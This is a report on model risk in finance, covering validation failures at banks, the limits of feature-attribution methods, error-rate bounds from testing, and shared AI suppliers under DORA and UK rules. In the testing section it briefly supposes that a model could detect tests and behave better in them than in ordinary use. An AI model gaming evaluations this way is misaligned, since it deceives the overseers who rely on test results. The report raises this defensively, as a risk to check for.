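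The first failure was in validation. The firm tested its risk model but not the connection between the model and the optimizer, where the programmers had made the mistake. The second failure was in how the firm acted on the result. The London team partly made up for these failures because it reported to a different manager and had begun testing after clients complained. By August 2009 it was close to finding the error, which made the order to keep quiet harder to follow. The case supports the usual advice to separate validators from developers, and also shows that validators need access to the code and a way to reach the board without going through the person who built the system.

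### Silicon Valley Bank's deposit assumptions

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. It put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, published a review of the failure on 28 April 2023.

One way to measure this risk is to estimate how a rise in rates would change the economic value of equity, which is the present value of what a bank owns minus the present value of what it owes. The result depends heavily on how long depositors will leave their money in the bank. A long-lasting deposit at a low rate becomes more valuable to the bank as rates rise, because replacing it would cost more. In the calculation, this reduces the present value of what the bank owes and offsets some of the loss on its bonds.

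Suppose a bank has $200 billion of assets and $180 billion of deposits, so its equity is worth $20 billion. Rates rise by two percentage points, and its assets lose 4% of their value for each point, or $16 billion. The outcome depends on the deposit assumption:

| Assumed fall in the value of deposits for each point | Offset from deposits | Loss of equity value |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (depositors leave sooner) | $7.2 billion | $8.8 billion (44%) |
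| 3.5% (depositors stay longer) | $12.6 billion | $3.4 billion (17%) |

If the bank's limit is 30%, the first row shows a breach and the second does not, even though the bank holds the same bonds and deposits in both.

These figures are invented, but Silicon Valley Bank made such a change. It had breached its limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it assumed that its deposits would last longer, which lowered the reported risk without any change in the bank's holdings. It based the change on a consultant's study and its own analysis. The Federal Reserve's reviewers found the assumption poorly supported, because the deposits had grown quickly, the bank had little history to draw on, its customers were unusual, and rising rates tend to make depositors leave sooner.

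On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March. The deposits were much less stable than the bank had assumed.

The new assumption alone did not cause the collapse. The bank already held the bonds, most of its deposits were above the insurance limit, and it had removed hedges that could have protected it against rising rates. By April 2022 rates were already rising, so reducing the risk would have meant accepting some losses. An honest breach report would have helped more in 2020 or 2021. But in 2022 the old assumptions still gave managers a reason to act, and the change removed it.

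The bank failed to act on the result. Managers knew about the model and its warning, but they changed the model instead of reducing the risk. Supervisors were also slow. They noted weaknesses in interest-rate risk management in several examinations but did not issue a formal finding on the bank's modelling until November 2022.

JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank both changed how they measured risk while they were over a limit. To make this harder, a bank that wants to change a model during a breach should have to keep reporting the old result beside the new one, and the old result should count against the limit until independent validators have explained the difference.

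### What a better list would have changed

| Case | Failed task | What an inventory entry would have shown | Would a better list alone have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase, 2012 | Acting on the result; validation was also weak | Manual spreadsheets; repairs with no deadline; reported risk half the old figure | No. The reviewers already knew about the model and its spreadsheets |
| Wells Fargo, 2010–2018 | Probably listing | A tool that helped decide who could keep their home, with no independent test of its fees | Possibly, if the entry had led to a high tier and a test |
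| AXA Rosenberg, 2007–2010 | Validation, then acting on the result | A new version in April 2007 with no independent check of the connecting code | Probably not. The firm knew about the system, and its chairman ordered silence about the error |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2022–2023 | Acting on the result | A longer deposit assumption, adopted after repeated breaches and with little supporting data | No. Managers knew about both the model and the breaches |

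An inventory entry could still have helped in the three cases where the firm knew about the system, provided that someone outside the business read it and could stop the system. For example, JPMorgan could have set its new model to expire if the repairs were not finished by a fixed date, so that the list prompted a decision instead of only recording the problem.

### Why the public record is misleading

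These four cases cannot show how often validation works, because when a validator stops a faulty model, no loss follows and there is usually nothing to publish.

Suppose banks build 100 seriously flawed models in a year, validators stop 90, and one of the remaining ten causes a public scandal. If banks had built only ten such models and validators had stopped none, there could still have been one scandal. The public record would be the same in both cases, so it doesn't show what share of flawed models validators catch.

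How these failures became public also shapes the sample. The press noticed JPMorgan's huge trades, and the Senate investigators wrote that the weaknesses in its risk management came to light "more or less by chance". Wells Fargo disclosed its error while searching for harm to customers, after other scandals had brought consent orders and $1 billion in penalties. AXA Rosenberg told the SEC about its error once examiners were at its offices. The SEC (2012) later credited a former senior executive with substantial cooperation in the investigation.

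The table probably underrepresents inventory failures. If nobody has recorded that a tool makes decisions, nobody is likely to test those decisions, and the people it wrongly refuses may blame their own circumstances. The table may therefore understate how much a better inventory would help.

Better evidence comes from checking models whether or not they have failed. The ECB's inspections of approved models came closer to doing this. Institutions can also record every system their validators rejected, restricted or sent back, with the reason and the likely harm. Pooling these records would give a rough count of the failures that validation prevented, which news reports and enforcement orders cannot provide.

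## Judging reliance on systems nobody can explain

JPMorgan's reviewers could have found the faulty formula by reading the spreadsheet. A large neural network has no such formula, because its output depends on millions or billions of numbers that training software adjusted automatically. If a bank rents the system from a supplier, it may not have access to those numbers. The bank then needs other reasons to trust the output.

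### An account of how the system works

Reviewers can use a good account of how a system works to reason about cases that nobody has tested. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, distinguishes interpretability from explainability. A model is interpretable if people can understand its inner workings, and explainable if they can give reasons for its outputs. A short decision tree is both. For a neural network, a bank can usually get only an explanation constructed after the output appears.

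Firms do not use these words consistently. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) record that some members, drawn from finance, technology and universities, thought the lack of agreed definitions could hinder risk management, while others cautioned against spending too long on definitions. An inventory can avoid the dispute by recording what an explanation lets a reviewer do, such as predict the system's output for a new case.

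Vendors rarely give accounts that good. Only 2% of respondents to ProSight's 2026 survey said vendors did very or extremely well at describing the black-box parts of their models, after 1% and 3% in the two previous years. Yet 96% had not ended a single vendor relationship over model-risk failings in the past three years, which gives vendors little reason to explain more.

A language model's explanation of its own output is weak evidence. Suppose a loan officer asks the tool that drafts credit memos why it called a borrower's cash flow stable. The tool will write a fluent answer, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that such explanations do not necessarily reflect how the model reached its conclusion. The officer can still check any facts in the answer, such as a revenue figure, against the borrower's file.

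### How well firms understand the AI they use

Only 34% of firms in the 2024 British survey said they completely understood their AI. The Bank of England attributed the gaps largely to third-party models.

The Bank of England and the FCA published a survey on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire. Third parties supplied 53% of the systems that firms rated highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. A Chinese summary of the Financial Times's coverage, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), reports that only 24% of firms said they understood third-party systems in depth, while 81% relied mainly on suppliers' safety assurances.

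The 24% and the earlier 34% come from different survey questions, so comparing them does not show that understanding fell. But firms now buy more of their most important AI from outside, and few claim to know it well. Firms in both surveys also rated their own understanding, and a firm that has never tested a system may overestimate how well it understands it.

### How SHAP and LIME explain a prediction

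Many firms try to explain opaque models with feature-attribution methods, which estimate how much each input, or feature, contributed to a prediction. In the 2024 British survey, 81% of firms using AI used some explanation method, and 64% used the Shapley method.

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, measures how much the prediction changes when it takes a feature into account. The answer depends on which other features it has already considered, so SHAP averages over all the possibilities. Suppose a model predicts one applicant's chance of default from income and debts:

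| What the calculation takes into account | Predicted chance of default |
|---|---|
| Neither (the average applicant) | 10% |
| Income only | 14% |
| Debts only | 12% |
| Both | 20% |

Income adds 4 points if SHAP includes it before debts (14 − 10) and 8 points if it includes it afterwards (20 − 12), for an average of 6. Debts add 2 or 6 points, for an average of 4. The 6 and 4 add up to the 10-point difference between this applicant and the average one. With 50 features there are more than a quadrillion combinations, so the software usually has to approximate.

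LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many copies of the applicant's record, changes each one slightly, and runs them all through the model. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. If "debts" has the largest number beside it in the formula, LIME ranks debts as the most important factor for this applicant. The formula may be wrong for anyone whose circumstances are very different.

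### Why correlated inputs mislead these methods

Both methods work best when the features are independent, meaning that knowing one reveals nothing about another. Financial features rarely are. For example, people with larger loans usually make larger monthly repayments. To separate their effects, a method may feed the model a $400,000 loan with a $50 monthly repayment. No real borrower has that combination, so the model has never learned what to predict for it, and the explanation is then based partly on a prediction that may be close to arbitrary.

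In 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority told firms that using such techniques on an AI model was "likely to mislead" them about which features matter. The warning was based on research by two Bank of England staff members, Cickovic and Serafino (2026), in *Explainability in machine learning*. They created two artificial data sets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one data set and mostly weakly correlated in the other, with a typical correlation of about 0.2. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus random noise, so the researchers knew exactly which features mattered most.

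They trained four kinds of model on each data set and applied four explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME. They compared each method's ranking of the features with the true ranking and repeated the exercise 500 times. A score of 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

The scores were close to 1 with independent features. With correlated features, the median scores typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs scored below zero. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the list or out of the top ten, while features with little or no influence rose into the top ranks. A bank has only one data set, so it cannot tell whether its run is a good one.

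The experiment was easier than real life in one respect, since the true relationship was a simple sum. But Cickovic and Serafino compared the explanations with the formula that generated the data, not with what each model had learned. If two features carry similar information, a model may rely on the less important one, so some of the errors may come from the models rather than the explanations. Either way, a validator cannot safely read the ranking as a list of what causes defaults.

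Other versions of SHAP account for correlation, but Cickovic and Serafino consider them impractical for routine use. One requires a reliable map of the causal links between features, which few projects have. A simpler remedy is to group related features, such as all those about debt, and report one figure for each group.

Even a correct attribution covers only the features the model uses. In 2019, women appeared to get lower credit limits on the Apple Card than men with similar finances, although gender was not an input. An attribution method cannot give weight to a missing input, so a validator would have to compare outcomes for men and women directly.

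Attribution methods are still useful for raising suspicions. If SHAP gives a large weight to the branch where a customer applied, someone should investigate, but a reassuring ranking does not justify skipping other tests.

### Whether good performance can replace an explanation

Some regulators treat an explanation as essential. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the central bank of the United Arab Emirates says firms must not consider a third-party model fit for purpose unless they fully understand it. A strict reading of this rule would exclude every commercial language model.

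Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that regulators could let firms use a complex model that falls somewhat short of their explanation standards if it performs clearly and significantly better than simpler ones. The firm would need safeguards such as frequent tests that the results are stable, continuous monitoring, and a mechanism that stops the model in extreme conditions. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, regulators could allow them only for certain kinds of loan, or set a stricter minimum on the result.

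The argument for this compromise is that banning a more accurate model also harms people. If an opaque fraud detector catches more theft than a readable one, customers lose money when the bank uses the readable one. However, Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute have questioned whether complex models always predict better. A bank also has to show that the opaque model performs better, which it can do within weeks for card fraud but hardly at all for loans to companies that almost never default. The compromise is therefore reasonable where errors are frequent and appear quickly, but the case for it is much weaker where serious failures are rare.

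Supervisors may eventually be able to check more for themselves. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Noor*, which involves the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the FCA, aims to build a prototype that supervisors can use to examine banks' models. If it depends on attribution methods, it will share their problems with correlated features.

### How much a clean test proves

A bank can test a system's behaviour without knowing how it works. For the credit-memo tool, testers could swap the applicant's name, add an irrelevant paragraph, or run the same file ten times, and the substance of the memo should stay the same. They should also test badly scanned and incomplete files, because the Prudential Regulation Authority has warned that firms often test models on clean data and then use them on messy data.

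Such tests can find particular faults, but to estimate how often the tool makes errors, the bank must check a random sample of the tool's ordinary work. According to the tool's inventory entry, the credit-review team compared 300 drafts with the borrowers' files. Suppose the team found no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding none in 300 drafts would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The bank can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%.

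In general, if the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of roughly 3 ÷ *n*:

| Clean cases | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors a year at that rate, for 1 million cases | Checking time at 5 minutes a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | About 100,000 | 2.5 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 250 hours |
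| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 100 | 2,500 hours |

The testing in the last row would take one person well over a year. Testing on that scale is practical for card payments, where customers report many of the errors themselves, but not for credit memos, which someone has to compare with a file. A bank that needs an error rate below 1 in 10,000 for memos will have to limit what the tool can do instead of testing it further.

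If the team finds one error in 300 cases, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%. The team would then need about 475 cases, still with only one error, to support the original 1%.

The calculation depends on three conditions that are easy to break. First, the checkers have to recognise errors. If they notice only 80% of them, 300 clean drafts support a bound of about 1.25%. Second, the cases have to be independent. If the 300 drafts cover only 30 borrowers, and the tool tends to get everything right or wrong for a given borrower, the team has checked only about 30 independent cases. Third, the sample has to resemble the work the tool will do, so drafts about small firms provide little evidence of how the tool will perform on large ones. Similarly, a hospital cannot assume that a prediction model will work as well on its own patients as it did elsewhere.

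Test results are also weaker evidence if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. It could give three hundred clean answers in testing and still behave worse at work. The bank can reduce this problem by checking outputs the model has already produced in ordinary use, where there was no test to detect.

### When the supplier changes the model

All of this evidence concerns one version of a system. If the supplier replaces the model without notice, the 300 clean drafts came from a system the bank no longer uses, and the count starts again from zero.

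Suppose the bank checks 250 drafts a month and the supplier updates the model every three months. The bank can collect at most 750 error-free drafts on one version, so even after ten years it cannot show that the error rate is below about 0.4%. If it does not know about the updates, it will pool 30,000 error-free drafts over that time and wrongly conclude that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

The simplest protection is a contract that fixes the version or requires notice of any change. The bank can also keep a set of 1,000 past cases and rerun them each week. If no conclusion changes after an update, the bank can use the 3 ÷ *n* rule to say with 95% confidence that the update has altered the conclusion in no more than about 0.3% of similar cases, so much of the older evidence is still useful. Staff have to compare the conclusions, not the wording, because a language model can word its answer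 differently each time it receives the same input.

### A record in use

A long record without complaints is easy to collect, but it is weak evidence when the people affected cannot see the error. Wells Fargo's calculator overstated fees, which led the bank to refuse eligible customers for years, and they had no way of knowing about the error.

The record can also leave out the cases a system misses. At the benefits office that suspends payments when a fraud score is high, suppose the score flags 200 of 10,000 claims and investigators confirm fraud in 150 of them. The office might report that the score is right 75% of the time, but nobody has investigated the other 9,800 claims. If the office checks 300 of those at random and finds six frauds, or 2%, it can estimate that the score missed about 196. On that estimate, the score caught only about 43% of all the fraud (150 of 346).

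Credit scores have the same gap, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Some lenders could approve a small random sample of applicants just below the threshold to gather some of this evidence, and accept the extra losses.

Even some of the 150 confirmed cases may be wrong, because an investigator who knows that the score was high may interpret an ambiguous bank statement as fraud. The office can test this by giving some investigators a mix of flagged and unflagged claims without the scores.

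### How many errors human reviewers catch

Most banks rely on people to catch AI's mistakes, and few use other checks. In ProSight's survey, 22% tested whether outputs were reasonable and 6% tested for bias, while 44% did not monitor or test individual uses of AI. Some of these uses may not matter much yet, since only 29% of respondents had any AI use in continuous, well-governed operation.

Few banks formally evaluate their human review, so there is little evidence of how many errors it catches. Individual cases show that human review can miss errors that are easy to find. MoneyAge's *Financial firms urged to balance AI benefits against growing risks* mentions fabricated citations, which a reader can check in minutes, and other AI-generated errors in consultancy reports, including some from Deloitte and EY. These cases don't give a catch rate, because nobody knows how many errors the reviewers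 stopped.

The volume of AI output makes the job harder. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026), which covers 628 firms, suppliers and regulators, concludes that manual review of AI-written code is becoming less effective because there is so much of it and it arrives so quickly. In the same report, 70% of financial firms named made-up or unreliable outputs as a major risk.

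A bank cannot work out its reviewers' catch rate from the number of corrections they make. Suppose the credit-memo tool produces 1,000 drafts a month and officers correct 14 of them. There may have been 14 drafts with errors, all of which the officers caught, or 40, of which they caught about a third.

The bank can estimate how many errors its officers catch by planting some. It takes 50 correct drafts, changes a figure or a conclusion in each, and mixes them into the officers' normal work over several weeks. If the officers catch 35, their catch rate is about 70%, though with so few drafts the true rate could be from about 56% to 81%. The 14 genuine corrections then imply about 20 genuine errors a month, six of which reached the lending decision. The planted errors should resemble the tool's real ones, and staff have to remove them before anyone acts on the memo. The officers should know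 that the bank does this but not when, since people are likely to read more carefully if they expect a test.

Two quicker checks can show that a review is a formality. The first is how long the reviewer spends on each decision. An officer who approves 40 memos in an hour spends an average of 90 seconds on each, which is too short to compare a memo with a borrower's accounts. The second is what information the reviewer can see. A clerk who receives a fraud score of 87 with no supporting facts has nothing to check it against, so the clerk's approval adds no evidence that the score is right.

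### What a fallback adds

A fallback limits the harm if the system is wrong or unavailable, but it gives no reason to believe the system's output. A bank has to try the fallback at full volume to know how much harm it would prevent.

Suppose a bank's eight officers each work eight hours a day and together produce 60 credit memos a day with the tool, at 40 minutes each. By hand, each memo takes three hours, so they can write only about 21 a day, or about a third of the usual number. "Officers write memos by hand" is therefore a true description of the fallback, but the fallback covers only the most urgent loans.

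The fallback also weakens as staff lose practice. In the Cambridge survey, 60% of traditional financial institutions were concerned about the loss of human oversight and "collective forgetting", compared with 42% of regulators. A bank can keep officers in practice by having them write some memos without the tool every month, which also gives it independent memos to compare with the tool's.

### Three questions for every entry

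An institution can apply all of this to each inventory entry by asking why people believe the output, what test would have shown it to be wrong, and what would happen if the system were withdrawn tomorrow. The answers for the two systems might look like this:

| Question | Credit-memo tool | Benefits fraud score |
|---|---|---|
| Why do people believe the output? | The team found no errors in 300 drafts, all from the current version | The supplier is well known and nobody has complained |
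| What test would have shown it to be wrong? | The comparison with borrowers' files, and the planted errors | None. The office has never checked unflagged claims or reviewed suspensions independently |
| What happens if it disappears tomorrow? | The bank writes about a third of its memos by hand and delays the rest | Staff go back to random checks; some fraud goes undetected |

The answer to the second question matters most. A test counts only if the system could have failed it, so a supplier's demonstration on cases the supplier chose does not count. If an owner cannot name such a test, the reliance is unexplained, however good the answer to the first question sounds.

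The third question helps decide what to do. The benefits office could withdraw its score without stopping any payments, so it has no good reason to keep suspending people's income on the score alone while it runs the missing tests. In the meantime, it could use the score only to choose which claims a person looks at first. A payments company might give the same answer to the second question about a system it could not run without. Switching that system off would cause immediate harm, so the company would have to keep it running under tighter limits while it tested the system and built a fallback.

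## Tracing suppliers that many institutions share

An institution can check every system on its own inventory and still miss a weakness it shares with others. For example, a hospital might buy a triage tool from one company and a bank might buy a document tool from another. The purchases look unrelated, even if both tools use the same foundation model. The developer of that model is a fourth party, meaning a supplier's supplier, and neither institution has a contract with it.

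An outage at a shared supplier stops all its users at once, but people notice it immediately and it usually ends within hours. A withdrawal can last for months or be permanent, because the developer has retired the model, had a dispute with a customer or received a government order. An error that appears in every user's systems at once is the hardest failure to notice, since the systems keep running. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that ECB researchers found one technology can expose financial institutions to common risks even when they use it for different tasks.

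### Five vendors and one model

Suppose ten institutions buy AI tools for the same function from five vendors, and each vendor has two of them as customers. A common measure of concentration, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, is the sum of the suppliers' squared shares. It runs from near 0, when there are many small suppliers, to 1, when there is only one. Now suppose four of the vendors build on one foundation model and the fifth uses another:

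| Layer | Shares | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors | 20% each | 5 × 0.2² = 0.20 | 5 |
| Foundation models | 80% and 20% | 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 | About 1.5 |

The last column is 1 divided by the index. The ten institutions have the equivalent of one and a half suppliers at the model layer, although they seem to have five.

Sharing a model can make simultaneous outages far more common without making any one institution's service worse. Suppose every tool is unavailable on 1% of days. If the five vendors fail independently, at least eight institutions lose their tools on the same day about once in 55,000 years. If four of the vendors fail only when their common model does, this happens three or four times a year. In both cases each institution loses its tool on three or four days a year, so it cannot detect the difference from its own records.

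A fallback can also fail at the same time as the main tool if both run on the same model. Suppose a payments company uses one vendor's fraud tool and keeps a second vendor's tool in reserve, and each is unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, the company has neither tool for about 53 minutes a year. If both run on the same model and fail only when it does, the company has neither for about 88 hours a year.

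The index counts every customer equally, so it can point to the wrong supplier. If the two institutions that use the fifth vendor handle 70% of all payments, the common model's share of payments is only 30% and the index falls to 0.58, but the supplier that looked like the alternative is now the greater concern. For essential services, it is better to calculate shares by how much activity depends on each supplier than by the number of contracts. The index also leaves out how long it would take to replace a supplier.

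When some vendors will not name the model they use, it is more honest to report a range. If three of the five vendors name the same model and the other two don't answer, the index is between 0.44 and 1.

### How concentrated AI suppliers are

In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, firms named their top three providers of cloud services, models and data. The three most often named providers in each category accounted for 73% of the names for cloud services, 44% for models (up from 18% in 2022) and 33% for data. In the 2026 survey, the three largest providers had 79% of reported cloud and computing relationships, according to DIGIT.

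These are shares of relationships, so a provider that supports one minor chatbot can count as much as one that supports a payments system. The 44% may understate concentration among models, because a firm may name the software company it pays and not the developer of the model the software uses.

In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76% of industry respondents use OpenAI's models, 57% use Google's and 35% use Anthropic's. These figures add up to well over 100%, so many firms use more than one developer. That protects a firm only if it can move a given task from one model to another. If a firm uses OpenAI for customer service and Google for fraud checks and cannot switch either task to the other developer's model, an outage at either developer would interrupt one of those tasks.

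In the 2026 survey, 40% of UK financial firms rated critical third-party dependencies as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected to do so within one to three years (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The share of AI systems that firms rated highly material fell from 16% in 2024 to 7%, but the number of such systems rose. A regulator that looked only at the percentage would wrongly conclude that the number had fallen. The ten firms with the most systems accounted for 43% of the total, so the way a few large firms rate their systems can change the overall share.

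### How the EU's register links functions to suppliers

Surveys show trends but rarely connect a particular supplier to a particular service. The European Union introduced registers for this purpose under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since 17 January 2025. Each firm lists its contracts with technology suppliers in a register and sends it to its national regulator every year. The regulators pass the registers to the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets.

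The register is a set of linked tables. The European Commission specified its fields in Implementing Regulation 2024/2956. For the credit-memo tool, a bank's entries might look like this:

| Table | What the bank records |
|---|---|
| Functions | Commercial lending, rated critical or important |
| Contracts | Contract 17 for document software, linked to commercial lending |
| Providers | The software company, its identification code and its parent company |
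| Supply chain | The foundation-model developer, as a subcontractor under contract 17 |
| Assessment | How hard the service is to replace, whether an exit plan exists, and the effect of losing it |

The identification codes and contract numbers connect the tables. A supervisor can start from the developer's identification code, find every contract that involves the developer, and follow those contracts to the functions they support at every firm.

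Two features of the design make AI harder to trace. Firms have to list a subcontractor only if it effectively underpins a service that supports a critical or important function. If a bank wrongly rates a function as unimportant, it doesn't have to look beyond its direct supplier, so a tiering mistake can also hide a fourth party. The regulation's list of service types includes data analysis, computing and several kinds of cloud service but has no category for AI models, so a supervisor looking for AI developers has to recognise them by name.

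### The quality of the register's data

Before official reporting began, the authorities held a voluntary trial, and the results appear in the European Supervisory Authorities' *ESAs workshop on DORA dry run lessons learnt and data quality* (2024). Firms submitted 1,039 registers. The authorities discarded 92 that failed basic technical checks and analysed the other 947. Only 6.5% of those, about 60 registers, passed all 116 quality checks.

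That figure makes the data look worse than they were. Half of the remaining registers failed fewer than five checks, and failures amounted to 2.5% of the data points submitted. The average bank's register had more than 11,000 data points, so even a careful bank could easily make one mistake. The exercise was run on a best-efforts basis, and the most common fault was a missing mandatory field.

However, the checks tested the form of the data more than its accuracy, looking for repeated keys, invalid dates, blank fields and identification codes that did not exist. A firm that left out half its suppliers could still have passed all 116 checks. The authorities advised firms that could not achieve both data quality and completeness to put quality first. That makes sense for calculating the shares of large, well-known providers, but it is the wrong priority for finding a supplier that nobody has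 noticed, because a missing row does more harm there than an invalid date.

Firms in the trial also rated 80% of their functions as critical (14,768 of 18,387). They may have been cautious, or they may have listed only their important functions. Either way, a label this common does little to help a supervisor decide where to look first.

The first official round followed in 2025. Every mandatory field now had to be filled in, and a missing value led to a request to resubmit. In *DORA Register of Information* (2025), the Association for Financial Markets in Europe, which represents large banks, named the register among the hardest parts of DORA because of its many data fields.

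According to Vixio's *Regulatory Reporting*, regulators made clear in 2026 that the grace period was over and raised the standard for data quality. Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF (2026), reported that only 40% of the firms required to file had done so by 16 March, ahead of the 31 March deadline. The European authorities then ran their own checks in April and could refuse a register. Filing close to the deadline leaves little time to correct mistakes, though it does not prove that the data is bad.

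The Central Bank of Ireland's filing portal used to show errors piecemeal, but it now shows several at once and describes them more precisely, according to the bank's *Reporting Registers of Information*. Any authority that builds a register could make the same change at little cost.

The registers also go out of date. Those that firms filed in 2026 describe their contracts on 31 December 2025, so a supervisor who used them to find the users of a model withdrawn in June would have data more than five months old. To be useful for AI, a register needs to be updated whenever a supplier changes the underlying model, or supervisors at least need a way to question all firms quickly in an emergency.

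DORA also requires firms to report major technology incidents, and supervisors can check the registers against these reports. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT related incidents* (2026) gives a total of 3,383 for 2025. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), third parties caused nearly a third of them. The number of separate supplier failures may be smaller, since one outage at a company with 40 customers could produce 40 reports. To find gaps in the registers, a supervisor could group the reports by supplier and check whether each supplier appears in the registers of the firms it disrupted.

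### How a supplier becomes critical

The European Supervisory Authorities use the registers to decide which suppliers to oversee directly. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes the process. The authorities collect the registers and assess each candidate with national regulators. They then notify the suppliers they consider critical, which can respond before the final decision. The authorities' criteria are the supplier's systemic importance, its role in critical functions and how easily firms could replace it.

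The European Commission set numerical thresholds for some of these criteria in Delegated Regulation 2024/1502. The main threshold is 10%, and it applies to the share of a category of firms, such as insurers, that relies on the supplier for critical or important functions. The authorities calculate this share both by number of firms and by total assets. Other tests concern the supplier's systemically important customers and the share of firms with no real alternative.

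Bad identification codes can change whether a supplier reaches the 10% threshold. Suppose 12% of insurers depend on one supplier, but 7% record it under its parent company's code and 5% under a subsidiary's. Unless someone connects the two codes, neither reaches 10%. In the trial, the codes for suppliers and their parents were the most problematic field.

DORA counts indirect reliance through subcontractors as well as direct contracts, so a model developer could qualify even if every financial firm reached it through another company's software. In the example of the ten institutions, the common model has an 80% share, far above the threshold, but the authorities would see this only if the firms had listed the developer as a subcontractor.

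In November 2025 the authorities designated 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. None is a dedicated AI model developer, although Google and Microsoft also develop models. The designations drew on contracts in force at the end of March 2025, when firms relied less on AI. On 2 December 2026, officials at a Paris conference said they expected dedicated developers to qualify in future but gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). AI companies have expressed interest in joining the scheme.

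The authorities can request information from a designated supplier, inspect its operations, recommend changes and, in some circumstances, impose penalties. The list includes some EU subsidiaries of American companies, but regulators' control over the American cloud providers could still be limited, according to *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026). The list also omits some widely shared suppliers. A-Team Insight points to Cloudflare, which carries and protects internet traffic for many websites and whose outages have disrupted trading venues.

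### Britain's regime and the global indicators

Britain also oversees critical suppliers directly, but it chooses them differently:

| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The three European Supervisory Authorities | The Treasury, usually on regulators' recommendation |
| Main test | Systemic importance, role in critical functions and ease of replacement, with some numerical thresholds | Whether a failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it |
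| Suppliers named | 19 | 9 |
| Dedicated AI model developers | None | None |

The British test for designating critical third parties comes from the Financial Services and Markets Act (Compare the Cloud, *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*). The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle companies. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

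A judgment-based test lets the Treasury act before a supplier crosses a fixed threshold, but outsiders cannot easily check why it left a company out. According to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*, members of Parliament have asked for AI providers to be designated, and British firms will have to report more about their third parties from 2027. Until then, British regulators will have less systematic data than their EU counterparts.

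Neither regime works quickly. HM Treasury (2024) expected each designation to take about six months after the regulators' recommendation. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* explains that British oversight also covers only the resilience of the services that a supplier provides to financial firms. Resilience mostly concerns keeping a service running and restoring it after a failure, so it does not easily cover a model that stays available but gives every bank the same wrong answer.

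In *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, proposed indicators that authorities can track. For AI suppliers, these cover how critical the service is, how concentrated the market is and how easily users could switch. A regulator can use them to see that dependence is growing, but needs linked entries like DORA's to identify the firms that would stop working if a particular model disappeared.

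### When the US government removed Anthropic's models

In 2026 the US government twice took action that cut users off from Anthropic's models. The two episodes are the closest thing to a test of whether institutions know where they depend on a model and how fast they can replace it.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The company had refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department and some other agencies had six months to phase the products out.

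Shortly before the order, Axios reported that the Pentagon had asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin how much they relied on Claude. The Pentagon apparently had no list that showed this for two of its largest contractors. Asking was sensible but would have been more useful before the dispute began.

Replacement time seems to have depended on how deeply the model was built into the work. Reuters reported that the State Department moved its internal chatbot to an OpenAI model within days. The Pentagon's six-month deadline suggests that officials expected its systems to take much longer, but this is weak evidence because a deadline reflects a guess. A federal judge in California blocked the order in late March, which gave agencies a reason to stop replacing Claude before anyone could see how long it would take.

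The second episode began on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

The withdrawal lasted 19 days. Suppose a bank had been running its credit-memo tool on one of those models. It would have needed perhaps two days to rerun its saved cases on a substitute, 25 hours of staff time to check 300 new drafts, and two weeks to get committee approval. It would have finished about when the original came back. Only a substitute the bank had already tested would have helped for most of those 19 days.

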